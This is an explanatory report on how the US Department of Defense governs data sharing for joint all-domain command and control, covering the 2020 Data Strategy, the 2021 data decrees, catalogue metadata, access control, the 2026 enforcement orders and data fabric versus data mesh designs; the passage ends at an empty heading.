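# Data sharing for US joint command and control: the 2020 Data Strategy, the 2021 data decrees and the data fabric

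## JADC2, the 2020 Data Strategy and the 2021 data decrees

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the approach the US Department of Defense hopes will link the command systems of all its armed services. Command and control means how commanders learn what is happening, decide what to do and pass orders to their forces. The domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. In 2023 the Department added "Combined" to the name to include allies, so newer documents use CJADC2. Since September 2025 the Department has also used "Department of War" as a second name. JADC2 depends on radios, satellites, software and training, and most basically on data that one service records and another can find, read and trust. The rules for that data come from the 2020 Data Strategy and a May 2021 memo in which Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks issued five "data decrees".

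### One service's sensor, another's weapon

Suppose an Air Force aircraft's radar detects a missile launcher, and the only weapon in range is an Army rocket battery. The battery needs the launcher's position and the time of the sighting in a form its computers can read. Traditionally, it could not get this data directly because each service built its own tactical network, and Army networks could not interface with those of the Navy or the Air Force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022), a briefing for Congress. Someone had to relay the information. That may be fast enough when commanders plan air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead, as US doctrine prescribes, but defense officials expect future commanders to have hours, minutes or perhaps seconds to decide.

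Officials often compare the goal to the ride-sharing service Uber, which uses the positions of riders and drivers from two separate apps to find the best match. JADC2 would match the launcher with the battery. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty, because Uber controls both apps and no one is jamming the phone network they run on. The Congressional Research Service also reports sceptics' doubts, which better data would not settle, about whether the technology is mature and affordable, whether any network can connect sensors and weapons reliably under electronic attack, and who would have the authority to give orders across domains.

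The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides the work into three functions. To "sense" is to collect and combine information from every domain and source, such as a radar track and a satellite image of the same valley. To "make sense" is to analyse that information, for example to determine whether an object is a launcher or a decoy, where it is going and which friendly troops are nearby. The Department expects artificial intelligence to speed up this analysis. To "act" is to decide and to send the decision to the people who must carry it out, including subordinate commanders who know their superior's intent well enough to continue if they lose communications.

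### Who runs the data work

Several offices share responsibility for JADC2, and they have often been renamed and moved. On the military side, the J6, the Joint Staff directorate for command systems and communications, was responsible for the JADC2 strategy. A Cross-Functional Team (CFT) chartered by the Deputy Secretary oversees how the Department carries the strategy out. Its members are generals, admirals and senior civilians from the combatant commands, the services, the defense agencies, the Joint Staff and the Secretary's office. The team discusses issues and makes recommendations. The Department of Defense says JADC2 "overlays" the existing development programs of the services and agencies, which continue. Because JADC2 had no official program or budget request, the Congressional Research Service was still suggesting in early 2022 that Congress ask how much it cost.

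The Chief Data Officer (CDO) was responsible for data policy. David Spirk took the post in June 2020 and was to coordinate the services' own data officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Issues Strategy to Better Harness Data*. In December 2021 Hicks announced a larger body, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) transferred the CDO's staff to the CDAO from 1 February 2022, but the CDO still reported through the Chief Information Officer (CIO). A statute required this, and Hicks asked for a draft bill to change it.

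The CDAO at first reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering (Congressional Research Service, *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, 2025). On 13 November 2026 it became the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Its programs continue under the new name. However, its website now lists only the head of the office and his deputy (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026), so outsiders cannot learn there who is in charge of data.

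### An old aim and the 2020 strategy

On 9 May 2003 the Department of Defense (2003) issued a Net-Centric Data Strategy. It abandoned an earlier method, "data administration", which tried to get the whole Department to agree on the definition of each data element and proved too cumbersome. The strategy instead called for people to label their data with metadata (data that describes other data), post it in shared spaces and list it in catalogues that even unforeseen users could search. Data was to be visible, accessible, understandable, trusted and interoperable. The 2020 Data Strategy kept all five goals and added two. It also reused a phrase about data being "advertised and available" when and where users need it, now as a test of progress.

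The 2020 text, which the Department of Defense's *Executive Summary* condenses to two pages, went through security review on 30 September 2020 under Hicks's predecessor, David Norquist. Its problem statement describes two main problems. Commanders and their partners could not get trusted data in real time, because the Department lacked the management to provide it. Where two systems could not exchange data, people too often filled the gap by hand, as when someone reads the launcher's position off one screen and types it into another, which added delay, complexity and risk of error. The statement also cites a shortage of data skills in the workforce.

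The first of the three focus areas in Norquist's strategy is joint operations in all domains; the others are decision support for senior leaders and business analytics. *Official Explains DOD Data Strategy* (Vergun, 2021) reports that Spirk presented joint warfighting as central to the strategy in March 2021. The CDO and the services' data officers were to work closely with the CFT, and the Joint Staff was to use exercises to identify the most important data gaps.

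The eight guiding principles include one on data for training AI, but the one on access is the most demanding for the people involved. The Department was to move from the "need to know", under which holders withhold information unless the person asking can show a need for it, to a "responsibility to provide". Sharing becomes the default, and holders may restrict it only where law or Department-wide policy requires this and where security, privacy or ethics are at stake. They can still restrict a good deal, since most data about military operations touches on security, but they now have to give the reason.

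The seven goals go by the acronym VAULTIS. The Department listed objectives under each goal by which it "will know it has made progress", and the table shows one objective per goal.

| Goal | What it means | One test of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Users can locate the data they need | A catalogue covers all of the Department's data sources |
| Accessible | Users can retrieve it | Documented, standard application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program requests data from another, give access to it |
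| Understandable | Users can find a description of its content and context | A comprehensive data dictionary has a controlled vocabulary |
| Linked | Users can exploit the relationships between data elements | Data carries globally unique identifiers |
| Trustworthy | Users can rely on it for decisions | Metadata on its protection and origin stays bound to it throughout its life |
| Interoperable | Producers and users represent and understand it alike | All systems, those of coalition partners included, have exchange specifications |
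| Secure | Users know that it is safe from unauthorized use and change | Audits cover all access, use and disposal |

The goals are separate because data can meet some and fail others. The battery's computer might find and retrieve the aircraft's track but still send rockets to the wrong place because the two services write coordinates differently. Or it might read the track correctly but be unable to match it to the launcher a satellite reported ten minutes earlier, and so count one launcher as two.

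The list of 34 objectives is a weaker yardstick than it looks, because none has a date and several would be hard to fail. Almost any office can say that it "executes data quality management techniques". The Department of Defense left measurement to implementation plans that each Component (a service, command, agency or office) was to write, using common measures from a council of data officers. But compliance with data policy was to be critical to the continued funding of new warfighting systems, and a "gate" for the authorization that a system needs before it may operate. The Department acknowledged that changing many existing systems would cost more than it was worth, so the demand for interoperable data applies mainly to what it buys in future. Older systems, such as an aircraft from the 1990s, may need their data translated until they are retired.

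### The memo of 5 May 2021

Hicks's three-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021), went to the senior leadership of the Pentagon, the combatant commanders and the directors of the defense agencies. She repeated the seven goals in the opening paragraph, then set out five decrees in a line or two each. She gave no examples and did not pair decrees with goals, but readers can infer what each decree forbids in practice and which goals it serves from its wording and the 2020 objectives.

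1. Components must maximise data sharing and the rights to use data, because all of the Department's data is an "enterprise resource". An office can therefore no longer turn down a request on the ground that the data is its own. The mention of rights reaches into contracts as well: a program manager who buys a radar without the right to use the data it produces has nothing to share. This decree turns the "responsibility to provide" into a rule and mainly serves accessibility.

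2. Components must publish their data assets in the Department's federated data catalog (a central index of data that stays where it is), along with common interface specifications. That rules out data sets known only to the people who run the system, and equally a catalogue entry that leaves the reader with no idea how to connect. Visibility is the obvious goal here. Understandability gains too, since the 2020 objectives call for catalogues with the purpose, owner and limitations of each data set.

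3. Data interfaces must be automated, machine-readable and open to systems outside, and must use industry-standard, non-proprietary technology. Open-source technology is a preference only. A spreadsheet that somebody e-mails every Monday does not comply, and neither does a feed in a format that belongs to one contractor. The decree serves accessibility and interoperability, and it is the one aimed most directly at the hand-made bridges of the 2020 problem statement.

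4. Components must store data so that it does not depend on particular hardware or software. A database that nobody can open once the contract for its software runs out would break this rule. In the 2020 strategy "data-centric" means just this, that data is the permanent asset and the applications come and go. Interoperability benefits, and so does access over the long run.

5. Components must follow the best industry practice in authentication, access management, encryption and monitoring, and must protect data at rest, in transit and in use. A program may not meet the sharing rule by taking off the locks. Nor is a strong wall around the network enough if the data lies open to anyone inside. This is the security goal.

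Two of the seven goals, making data linked and making it trustworthy, have no decree of their own. None of the five decrees requires the unique identifiers that would link data, or the checks on quality and origin that would make it trustworthy. A Component could therefore obey all five and still publish incorrect position data through an excellent interface. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) made better data quality one of the first priorities of data management, which suggests that the Department had noticed the gap.

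The rest of the memo assigns responsibility for the decrees and provides some means of carrying them out. The CDO "shall have access to all DoD data", helps to settle disputes over sharing and oversees the Data Strategy. The right of access was not new. Hicks's memo of February 2022 traces it to section 903 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. The right lets the CDO see the Army's data, for example, but does not put that data into an Air Force system. To do that, the CDO needs either the first decree and a Component willing to follow it, or a ruling in a dispute, and the memo sets no timetable for rulings.

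Hicks made Advana the single authoritative platform for data management and analytics for the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary and their principal staff, with inputs from all Components. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) recounts that Advana, short for Advancing Analytics, began as a tool for the Department's comptroller. Anyone who wanted to use a different platform needed approval from both the CDO and the Component's own data officer. Hicks chose no platform for joint operations. The CDO was to work with the Joint Staff, the CFT and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, later part of the CDAO, and to scale up whatever had already worked in operations and exercises.

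The CDO had to give Hicks a status report on five pieces of work by 15 June 2021. Three of them were due in full by 1 July: an assessment of whether the CDO should become independent of the CIO, options for speeding up the adoption of data tools, and a plan with milestones for closing gaps in data storage, access, security and management. A review of all data platforms, with a view to merging some and replacing those that did not fit an open standard, was due on 1 September, and an analysis of the Department's data talent was due on 1 October.

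All of these dates are deadlines for reports; none is a deadline for a Component to publish its data or open an interface. The memo sets no penalty for ignoring the decrees and does not adopt the 2020 funding gate. It also provides no dedicated money; Components are to appoint data leaders "provided with resources and authority", presumably out of their existing budgets. Still, the Deputy's Management Action Group, one of the Pentagon's senior forums, was to rely on Advana, so a service that wanted its own figures considered there had good reason to supply them. Radar programs had no comparable incentive to share targeting data.

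The services' own accounts suggest that the lack of compulsion had consequences. Five years after the decrees, the Department of the Air Force (2026) listed "insufficient standards and enforcement for data sharing and discovery" among its problems in its April 2026 data strategy. The Department of War's leadership had turned to enforcement in January 2026 with an order that was one of three memoranda on AI, data and innovation. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates the memoranda to 9 January.

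### The 2022 JADC2 strategy and the missing one of 2026

Until March 2022 the data rules and the JADC2 effort lived in separate documents. The public summary of the JADC2 strategy, which came out that month, brought them together. It has five lines of effort, and the first is to establish a "Data Enterprise". (The others concern people, technology, nuclear command and control, and sharing with allies and partners.) Under it the Department of Defense set six objectives:

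- minimum criteria for tagging data with metadata
- standardized data interfaces
- common practices for making data available and giving access to it
- best practices in data security
- information technology standards that conform to JADC2
- continued work on the seven VAULTIS goals

Most of this is familiar from Hicks's memo, though the memo's rule on storage has no objective of its own. The useful addition is the metadata minimum, because a catalogue of inconsistently or barely tagged data is of little help to a commander in a hurry. The strategy also looks to a "data fabric", a common layer of interfaces and services between systems. Like the Data Strategy, the public summary has no dates or quantities. The end states and tasks are in a separate implementation plan, so readers cannot judge from the summary alone whether the Data Enterprise is on schedule.

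The Department of Defense's 2023 strategy "builds upon and supersedes" both the 2020 Data Strategy and the 2018 AI strategy. The change is limited, since the new strategy keeps VAULTIS, tells Components to assess their data against it and endorses Hicks's memo by name. It does distribute the work differently, making the people who produce data in each subject area responsible for owning it and managing it as a product, with its users in mind.

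A successor to the 2023 strategy is overdue. The Air Force released its own strategy on 20 April 2026, according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*. That strategy twice cites a "2026 Data Strategy for the Department of War" and marks it "pending" both times. No published version could be found as of early December 2026. Until one appears, the 2023 strategy remains the Department-wide text on data, and a new strategy would replace the data part of that document rather than the 2020 strategy.

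The services are also setting their own data rules. *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the Marine Corps issued a directive dividing its data into 26 domains. Each domain has an "associate data officer" who must appoint data stewards, which Norquist's 2020 strategy had promised for the whole Department. The directive requires Marine Corps systems to connect through the Department's War Data Platform and the Navy's Jupiter, and anyone who wants to link a data source directly to another platform will need a waiver.

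## Cataloguing a data set as the decrees require

Cataloguing begins with a named person, as does the Marine Corps directive. According to Harper, a data steward must make approved data sets and their metadata discoverable and usable on the shared platforms, track availability, quality and latency (delay), and help remove obstacles. The steward then describes the data set, marks its classification and the countries that may see it, publishes the entry, opens an interface and arranges access for people who ask. The later steps depend heavily on the marks, which are also where a cautious office can most easily make mistakes.

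### The index and the owners

Hicks's second decree requires Components to publish their data assets in a federated data catalog but doesn't specify what an entry should contain. David Spirk, then the Chief Data Officer, set out the minimum metadata for an entry in a memo. The Department of Defense lists that memo among its resources for offices preparing data for AI.

The memo organizes the catalogue as a hub with spokes. Advana, the hub, holds the index that people search. The Components, the spokes, keep the data on their own systems and are responsible for its quality. An analyst in Hawaii who needs radar tracks finds the entry in Advana, reads who owns the data and how to get it, and goes to the owner's system to retrieve it. This avoids copying everything into one place, but the index holds only what the owner last sent. If the owner moves the tracks to a new server and forgets to update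 the entry, the analyst is sent to an address that no longer works.

Spirk's table has 24 fields for a data set, and 21 of them are compulsory. Suppose an Air Force squadron keeps a year of tracks from three ground radars on a Pacific island. The core of its entry might look like this (the labels are plain descriptions, not the memo's own field names):

| What the entry records | Invented example |
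|---|---|
| Title and identifier | Island air surveillance tracks, 2026, with a code that no other data set has |
| Content | Time, position, altitude, speed and probable type of each aircraft detected |
| Owner and steward | The squadron, with an office telephone number and e-mail address |
| Period and updates | From 1 January 2026, with new tracks added every ten minutes |
| Units | Latitude and longitude in degrees, altitude in metres |
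| Known limits | Misses low aircraft behind the northern ridge |
| Classification and releasability | Secret, releasable to Australia and the United Kingdom |
| Data dictionary | A link to the definition of every column |
| Access | The address of the interface and the way to request an account |

The line on known limits is probably the most useful one for a commander, who might otherwise assume that an empty screen means no aircraft are present. It would also be useful to an enemy pilot, so the entry needs its own classification, and there has to be a catalogue at each classification level.

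An office with 400 data sets has to fill in 21 compulsory fields for each, or 8,400 values in all, and then keep them accurate. Pasting the same vague description into all 400 entries is tempting and satisfies the rule, but it doesn't help anyone using the catalogue.

The services have added their own orders. The U.S. Army's *Expanded Guidance on the Mandatory Implementation of Army Data Services Requirements* (2024) details a rule requiring offices to register metadata about all Army data assets. *Army Data Modernization and Centralization to Vantage* (2025) tells people who want business or readiness data to search the Army Data Catalog first. It also orders every Army organization to start moving such data onto one central platform, Vantage. This differs from Spirk's idea because the data no longer stays with its owner.

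The hub has changed in the same direction. In January 2026 the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) split Advana into three programs, on the ground that its architecture had grown too complex. One is the War Data Platform, which is now also the usual name for Advana as a whole. The platform takes recurring feeds from 70 systems that hold most of the Department's financial data, according to *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, 2026). Comptroller Jules Hurst said that modernizing all the source systems within two years was not feasible, so his staff extract the data instead. That seems a sensible workaround for an audit, but it suits radar tracks less well, because a copy of a moving aircraft's position is soon out of date.

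### How the mark admits or refuses an ally

After the squadron publishes the entry, the third decree requires it to provide an API. Another program can send the API an area and a time period and get back the matching tracks. The squadron publishes the API's specification alongside the entry so that a programmer elsewhere can build the connection without contacting anyone.

The last step is to control access. Traditionally, the data's owner keeps a list of permitted users and adds names by hand. Attribute-based access control replaces the list with a rule. When someone requests the data, software compares facts about the person (nationality, clearance, job) with facts about the data (classification, releasability) and sometimes with the circumstances, such as the network in use.

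Suppose a British officer with a Secret clearance requests the island tracks from a headquarters in Hawaii, over an approved network. Her clearance matches the classification, her country is on the releasability list and her job gives her a reason to ask, so the software gives her access. It refuses a Japanese officer at the next desk, who has an equivalent clearance and the same job, because Japan is not on the list. If the steward adds Japan, every qualified Japanese officer can get access at the next request, without anyone opening individual accounts.

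The software controls access correctly only if the mark is correct. If an overcautious steward marks the tracks for Americans only, the software will shut out the British officer, as designed. A missing mark should have the same effect, since a safe system denies access unless the data is marked as shareable. A single mark also covers the whole set, so if the Department may not share the output of one of the three radars with foreigners, the steward must either restrict all the tracks or separate that radar's rows from the rest.

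The Department has pushed this method rather gently. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Enhancing enterprise data access and availability* describes a 2024 CDAO memo that "encourages" Components to work out what they need for dynamic access decisions and to evaluate audited, read-only access to the shared data platforms.

### What travels with a tactical message

The Department's Metadata Guidance of January 2023 sets ten baseline requirements for metadata and describes six functions that metadata serves. It makes an allowance for tactical links, because a message to a rocket battery, unlike a catalogue entry on a server, cannot carry a page of description. Only critical metadata, such as an identifier and the time, travels with the message. The rest stays in storage and can be found using the identifier.

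Some illustrative numbers show why. The time to send a message, leaving aside error correction and other overhead, is

time = 8 × (bytes of message + bytes of metadata) ÷ link speed in bits per second.

A 100-byte track report with 24 bytes of metadata (a 16-byte identifier and an 8-byte time) takes 8 × 124 ÷ 9,600, or about 0.10 seconds, to send over a link of 9,600 bits per second. With 1,000 bytes of metadata, it takes 0.92 seconds. The difference hardly matters for one report, but a full round of updates for 50 aircraft takes about 5 seconds with 24 bytes of metadata per report and 46 seconds with 1,000. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers about 1.3 kilometres in 5 seconds and 11.5 kilometres in 46.

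However, a battery that loses its connection to the store cannot use the identifier to look up where the track came from or how far to trust it. Crews would have to load that information beforehand or do without it.

### What the Defense Innovation Board heard

In October 2023 the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory panel led by Michael Bloomberg, how to build up its "data economy". Over 90 days the Board spoke with almost 100 data leaders from the Defense Secretary's office, the services, the combatant commands and the defense agencies, and also heard from company executives and universities. Its January 2024 report, *Building a DoD Data Economy*, found that the data decrees had "proven difficult to operationalize and scale" and blamed "unfocused implementation". The strategies described the end state but gave no specific approach to data access.

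People relied too much on personal connections to get data, and a catalogue should make those connections unnecessary. Too many systems close to the fighting still had no API. In certain situations the Postal Service was the fastest reliable way to move large amounts of data, though the Board cites only one anonymous interview for this. Guidance on how to classify information was often missing, full of errors or out of line with Department policy, so a steward who wanted to mark a data set correctly might have had no reliable guidance to follow.

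The Board credited the decrees with speeding up central data management, and Advana had grown from 40,000 to 111,000 registered users. But the growth was uneven across classification levels. The CDAO counted about 475 business systems at the unclassified level and 50 at the Secret level, while users described the Top Secret version of Advana as non-existent, little known or hard to get into. The platform was therefore weakest at the levels joint operations need most, since most targeting data is classified.

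All this evidence comes from interviews. The Defense Innovation Board did not sample catalogue entries or time any requests, and many of the people it interviewed were data officials, who have reason to see security offices as the obstacle. The study is useful for identifying the kinds of problems that occur, but it gives little indication of how common each one is.

Its main remedy was a law. The Board wanted Congress to require data rights in every vendor agreement, covering data from commercial platforms and from technology developed with Department money. Inside the Pentagon it proposed:

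- a memo from the Deputy Secretary to spell out the CDAO's powers beyond "access to data"
- a recurring meeting of the Deputy's Management Action Group to evaluate the data leaders of the services and combatant commands
- a central fund for data work, once those two were in place
- service data chiefs who report to their secretaries and military chiefs, and no longer to their chief information officers
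- training in data for contracting officers
- tools that automate decisions on classification

The Board wrote that the Department "does not need more data strategies". It also recommended moving from "need to know" to a "responsibility to provide", a principle the Department had already adopted in 2020. Little had apparently changed since then, as the Board had to propose it again.

### Why owners refuse

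The Board wrote of "data hoarding", and INFORMS (2026), the operations research society, published an account of the Army's data governance that describes "fiefdoms". Data owners are sometimes wrong to refuse to share, as both terms imply, but they also have reasons for refusing.

An officer who shares data that later leaks may lose their career, while one who refuses, and so delays a plan by a week, will probably face no penalty. One serviceman complained to the Board that airmen often came to him with ideas for apps, but went back to pen and paper when the cyber office asked what would happen if the Russians got into the database. The question was fair, but nobody weighed that risk against the drawbacks of pen and paper.

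Another reason is that the supplier may have kept the rights to the data under its contract. Owners may also fear, with some justification, that people unfamiliar with the data will misread it. For example, someone who does not know about the northern ridge will conclude that no aircraft fly there.

The most serious reason is that a collection of data can reveal a secret that no single record contains. One track from the island shows where one aircraft was at one moment, but a year of tracks shows the radars' range, their blind spots and the nights they shut down for maintenance. An analyst who added fuel deliveries and repair records from two other catalogues might work out how many sorties the island could support in a war. Even if every record carried the correct mark, the collection would deserve a higher one. Attribute-based control does little to prevent this if it checks each request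 separately, since a user could collect the whole year of tracks through ten thousand requests that are each harmless. People who spoke to the Defense Innovation Board raised the related need to protect and anonymize data when an office combines it with someone else's.

This argument is a good reason not to hand out long histories in bulk, and to be more careful with a central store than with an index, but it does little to justify keeping a launcher's current position from the battery that has to hit it. An owner worried about pooling can offer an interface that returns only the last ten minutes of tracks, cap the number of records and log who asks for what. These options make a flat refusal harder to defend.

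### The orders of January 2026

Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026 is mostly about deploying AI, but one paragraph is meant to stop data owners from having the final say on refusing access. It directs the CDAO to "enforce" the data decrees (Department of War, 2026). Components had 30 days, until 8 February, to deliver their current catalogues, which must show system interfaces, data assets and means of access at every level of classification. The Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security had the same deadline for setting up ways to use intelligence data. The CDAO may direct the release of any of the Department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose. A Component that denies a CDAO request must justify this within seven days to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who resolves the matter or refers it to the Deputy Secretary.

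These are real powers, which Hicks's memo lacked. Owners can expect a sceptical hearing, because the Under Secretary who hears their justification is also the CDAO's superior. But the seven-day rule covers only requests from the CDAO, so it doesn't help an Army captain whom an Air Force office turns down unless the CDAO takes up the case. Any release must also be "consistent with security guidelines", which leaves a determined owner some room to withhold data. And since the order was to hand over "current" catalogues with available updates, a Component could comply by delivering a thin catalogue if that was all it had.

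The Department does not appear to have published how many Components met the deadline, how many refusals reached the Under Secretary or whether the CDAO has ever ordered a release. Visible progress is mainly in financial data. In September 2026, an auditor gave the War Data Platform a clean opinion on its financial controls, according to Newsroom America. Financial data has outside auditors and a 2028 target for a clean audit, while radar data has neither. The platform is also being rebuilt. Accenture Federal Services won a five-year integration order worth over $821 million, as Vincent notes, and DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) cites people familiar with the deal who were uneasy about how the government had handled it.

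Counting catalogues would reveal little, because a large catalogue can still fail its users. An outsider could test one by drawing 100 entries at random. An entry is stale if the contact has left, the address is dead or the last update is two years old. Without a data dictionary, a programmer may be unable to tell whether a column headed "ALT" holds feet or metres. The worst failure, an owner who refuses a request for the data or never answers it, appears only when someone asks. If 90 of the 100 entries are current, 70 have a dictionary and 40 yield the data within a week, at most 40 are useful, and even their data may be wrong. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined whether the non-financial data flowing into Advana were correct.

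The Army has the closest thing to a public test of access. In April 2026 it set up the Army Data Operations Center, a task force that takes requests from units that cannot get the data they need. Its director, Colonel Reginald Evans, said in November that the work had shown from the first day that "we also have a data access problem". This was almost two years after the Army's guidance on compulsory registration. *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year* (Harper, 2026) reports that problems that at first took perhaps two months to solve now take days. The claim comes from the center's own deputy, who did not say how many cases it covers. It suggests that many of the barriers were procedures that a small team could clear. The team still works with borrowed staff, and the Army has extended the pilot to 1 October 2027 while it decides whether to make the center permanent.

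## Connecting the services' systems by data fabric or data mesh

The Army's task force finds data for one unit at a time. Linking whole systems across the services is a bigger job, and in January 2021 the Department had not yet agreed what to call the link between them. The Air Force was building its Advanced Battle Management System, the Navy had Project Overmatch, and the Army was running the Project Convergence experiments. Lieutenant General Dennis Crall, the J6 director, thought that JADC2 work had largely been "anything goes" and could not stay that way, according to C4ISRNET's *Getting away from ‘anything goes’*. On 26 January he brought more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians to Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland to agree on common data practices.

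### The definition agreed at Aberdeen

Eimers's *Data Summit Syncs Joint Strategy, Standards* (2021) reports that the participants spent more than an hour on the term "data fabric" and settled on "a DoD federated data environment for sharing information through interfaces and services". The environment is meant to let partners discover, understand and exchange data across all domains, command levels and security levels. Brigadier General Rob Parker, who headed the CFT, said in Breaking Defense's *OSD, Joint Staff Double Down On DoD-Wide Data Standards* that the J6 was "relatively surprised" to get agreement within hours. He said the Defense Innovation Board and some industry experts then looked at the definition and found it "pretty solid".

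The definition may have won quick agreement partly because it names no product, format or standard, so each service could say that its own project already fitted. The Department of the Air Force still uses nearly the same wording in its 2026 strategy, though it describes a fabric as only a "design concept". The summit also identified five components, which gave the staff something more definite to work on: metadata tagging, common interfaces, access control, security and infrastructure. All five reappear in some form in the 2022 JADC2 strategy. Crall accepted that "one size does not fit all", but wanted to remove differences that brought only risk and expense. Some of these differences lie within a single service. The F-22 and the F-35, both Air Force fighters, could not share information, partly because the Air Force had bought them with different communication systems, according to *Battle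 Management* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

### From an Air Force store to an Army command post

The Army had already tried a small version of the idea in a laboratory at Aberdeen. DataONE, an Air Force data environment, passed data to Rainmaker, the Army's data fabric. Rainmaker could then feed the Command Post Computing Environment, the software that gives Army staffs their map of the battle. The two services use different message formats, and the Army got round this with an API. It described the exchange only in outline, but for the missile launcher and the rocket battery the steps would be roughly these:

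1. The aircraft's radar track reaches DataONE, which stores it in the Air Force's format, with the position in latitude and longitude and the altitude in feet.
2. Rainmaker asks the API for all launchers that aircraft have seen within 50 kilometres of the battery in the last five minutes. DataONE checks that Rainmaker may have the tracks and sends them.
3. Software converts each field. Feet become metres, latitude and longitude become an Army grid reference, and the Air Force's code for a launcher becomes the Army's.
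4. Rainmaker passes the converted track to the command post, where it appears on the map. It can send the same track to other Army systems without a new connection to the Air Force.

Portia Crowe, a data officer for the Army's network modernization team, told C4ISRNET that the last step was the main gain, because the Army could now connect "one system to many". The Army called the demonstration a success but gave no figures for speed or errors, and it took place in a laboratory, where networks are better than on a battlefield.

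The saving is a matter of arithmetic. If each of 20 systems connects directly to every other, engineers have to build and maintain

20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 connections.

Connecting 20 systems directly to one another takes 190 connections, while connecting each one to a common layer takes 20. Adding a 21st system takes 20 more direct connections, or one more to the common layer. CDAO's *Combined Joint All-Domain Command & Control (CJADC2)*, a set of slides for industry, describes the existing practice as building a separate pipeline by hand for each combination of data source, application and mission thread (the chain of steps from finding a target to striking it). CDAO calls the result an "exponential explosion". The growth is multiplicative rather than exponential, but 10 sources, 5 applications and 4 threads could still require 200 pipelines.

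These figures slightly overstate the advantage of the common layer. Few systems need to exchange data with all the others, and if each of the 20 needs only three partners, 30 direct connections are enough. The common layer is also a large piece of software, and when it fails, all 20 systems lose their connections.

A harder problem is that the services may use the same word to mean different things, which converting the format does not fix. Suppose an Air Force crew labels a vehicle "hostile" once it has identified the vehicle as the enemy's, while an Army battery uses that label only for vehicles it has permission to attack. The label converts without an error, and the battery wrongly concludes that it has permission to fire. "Position" is also ambiguous, because it can mean where radar last detected a launcher or where software predicts the launcher is now. If the launcher is driving at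 15 metres per second, the two positions differ by 600 metres after 40 seconds.

The Department of the Air Force wants to solve this with a common ontology, an agreed set of concepts and the relationships between them, that every part of the service must conform to. This sounds like the "data administration" that the Department gave up in 2003 because it was too cumbersome. The Air Force also admits it is short of ontology specialists. Agreeing on the few dozen terms that targeting needs would be a more realistic start.

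### The four principles of a data mesh

A data fabric is mainly software, while a data mesh is mainly a way of assigning responsibility for data. CDAO based its design on four mesh principles. In the table, the target-quality tracks, the munitions and the API registry are CDAO's examples, and the rest are invented.

| Principle | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain ownership | The people who know the data best own it and answer for it | A squadron owns its radar tracks, and a supply command its stock figures |
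| Data as a product | Owners publish data that they maintain for other people's use | Tracks accurate enough for targeting, or a list of available munitions |
| Self-service platform | Shared tools let owners publish and users search without a central team | A registry of APIs and ready-made format converters |
| Federated governance | All domains follow some common rules, which software enforces where it can | The platform rejects a track with no time or classification |

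CDAO also meant to give the owners money and engineers to build their interfaces. Hicks's decrees had ordered the interfaces and provided neither.

In practice, a data fabric and a data mesh differ most in who does the work. With a fabric, a central team builds most of the connectors and converters. It can put its best engineers on the most urgent links, but everyone else has to wait. A mesh moves the work to the data's owners, who know its limits, such as a radar's inability to see behind a ridge. Each owner then needs people who can build and run an interface, and the Air Force lists a lack of resources and manpower for data among its problems.

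Fabric and mesh also differ in who corrects errors. Suppose the battery receives a launcher position that is in the sea. If a faulty converter caused the error, the fabric team can repair it. If the radar itself is wrong, the team can correct only its own copy, and anyone who gets the track by another route still gets the bad position. In a mesh, the data's owner corrects the product once for everyone. The Air Force plans to put a general or senior civilian in charge of each domain to oversee such work, which will help only if that person cares about complaints from outside the service.

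Dependence on one vendor is a bigger danger with a fabric than with a mesh, because the company that supplies the fabric may end up holding all the converters. Replacing that company then means rebuilding them. A mesh spreads the risk if its interfaces follow open specifications, but one company may still own the shared platform.

Neither a data fabric nor a data mesh helps much by itself when jamming cuts the links, because the battery cannot reach a central fabric or a squadron's server across an ocean. It needs a local copy made beforehand, so CDAO included "priority caching", which keeps the most important data close to the user. Caching helps more with a count of rockets than with the position of a moving launcher, which goes out of date sooner.

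The Department can use both approaches, since a fabric can carry the data products that owners in a mesh publish. The Army decided on this combination in 2022. Bailey reports in *Demystifying data across the force* (2022) that officials at a panel that October described the Army's fabrics as a "catcher's mitt" for sensor data. Commanders still had to get the right data to the right place in time, so the Army added a mesh layer on top to turn the data into products, such as target information and weather, and share them through APIs. It also wanted an architecture "free of vendor lock", in which a small company could replace one part without changing the rest.

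The Department of the Air Force turned to a data mesh because it relied on central platforms that often held only incomplete feeds, each built for a particular use, and on point-to-point connections that delayed missions, duplicated data and worried security staff. The 2026 strategy leaves the data with the domains and adds a "thin" shared layer with a catalogue, search tools, an API gateway and identity checks. This was still a plan in April 2026, when the department said it lacked both a self-service catalogue and the means to manage its APIs.

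### The joint layer and the experiments

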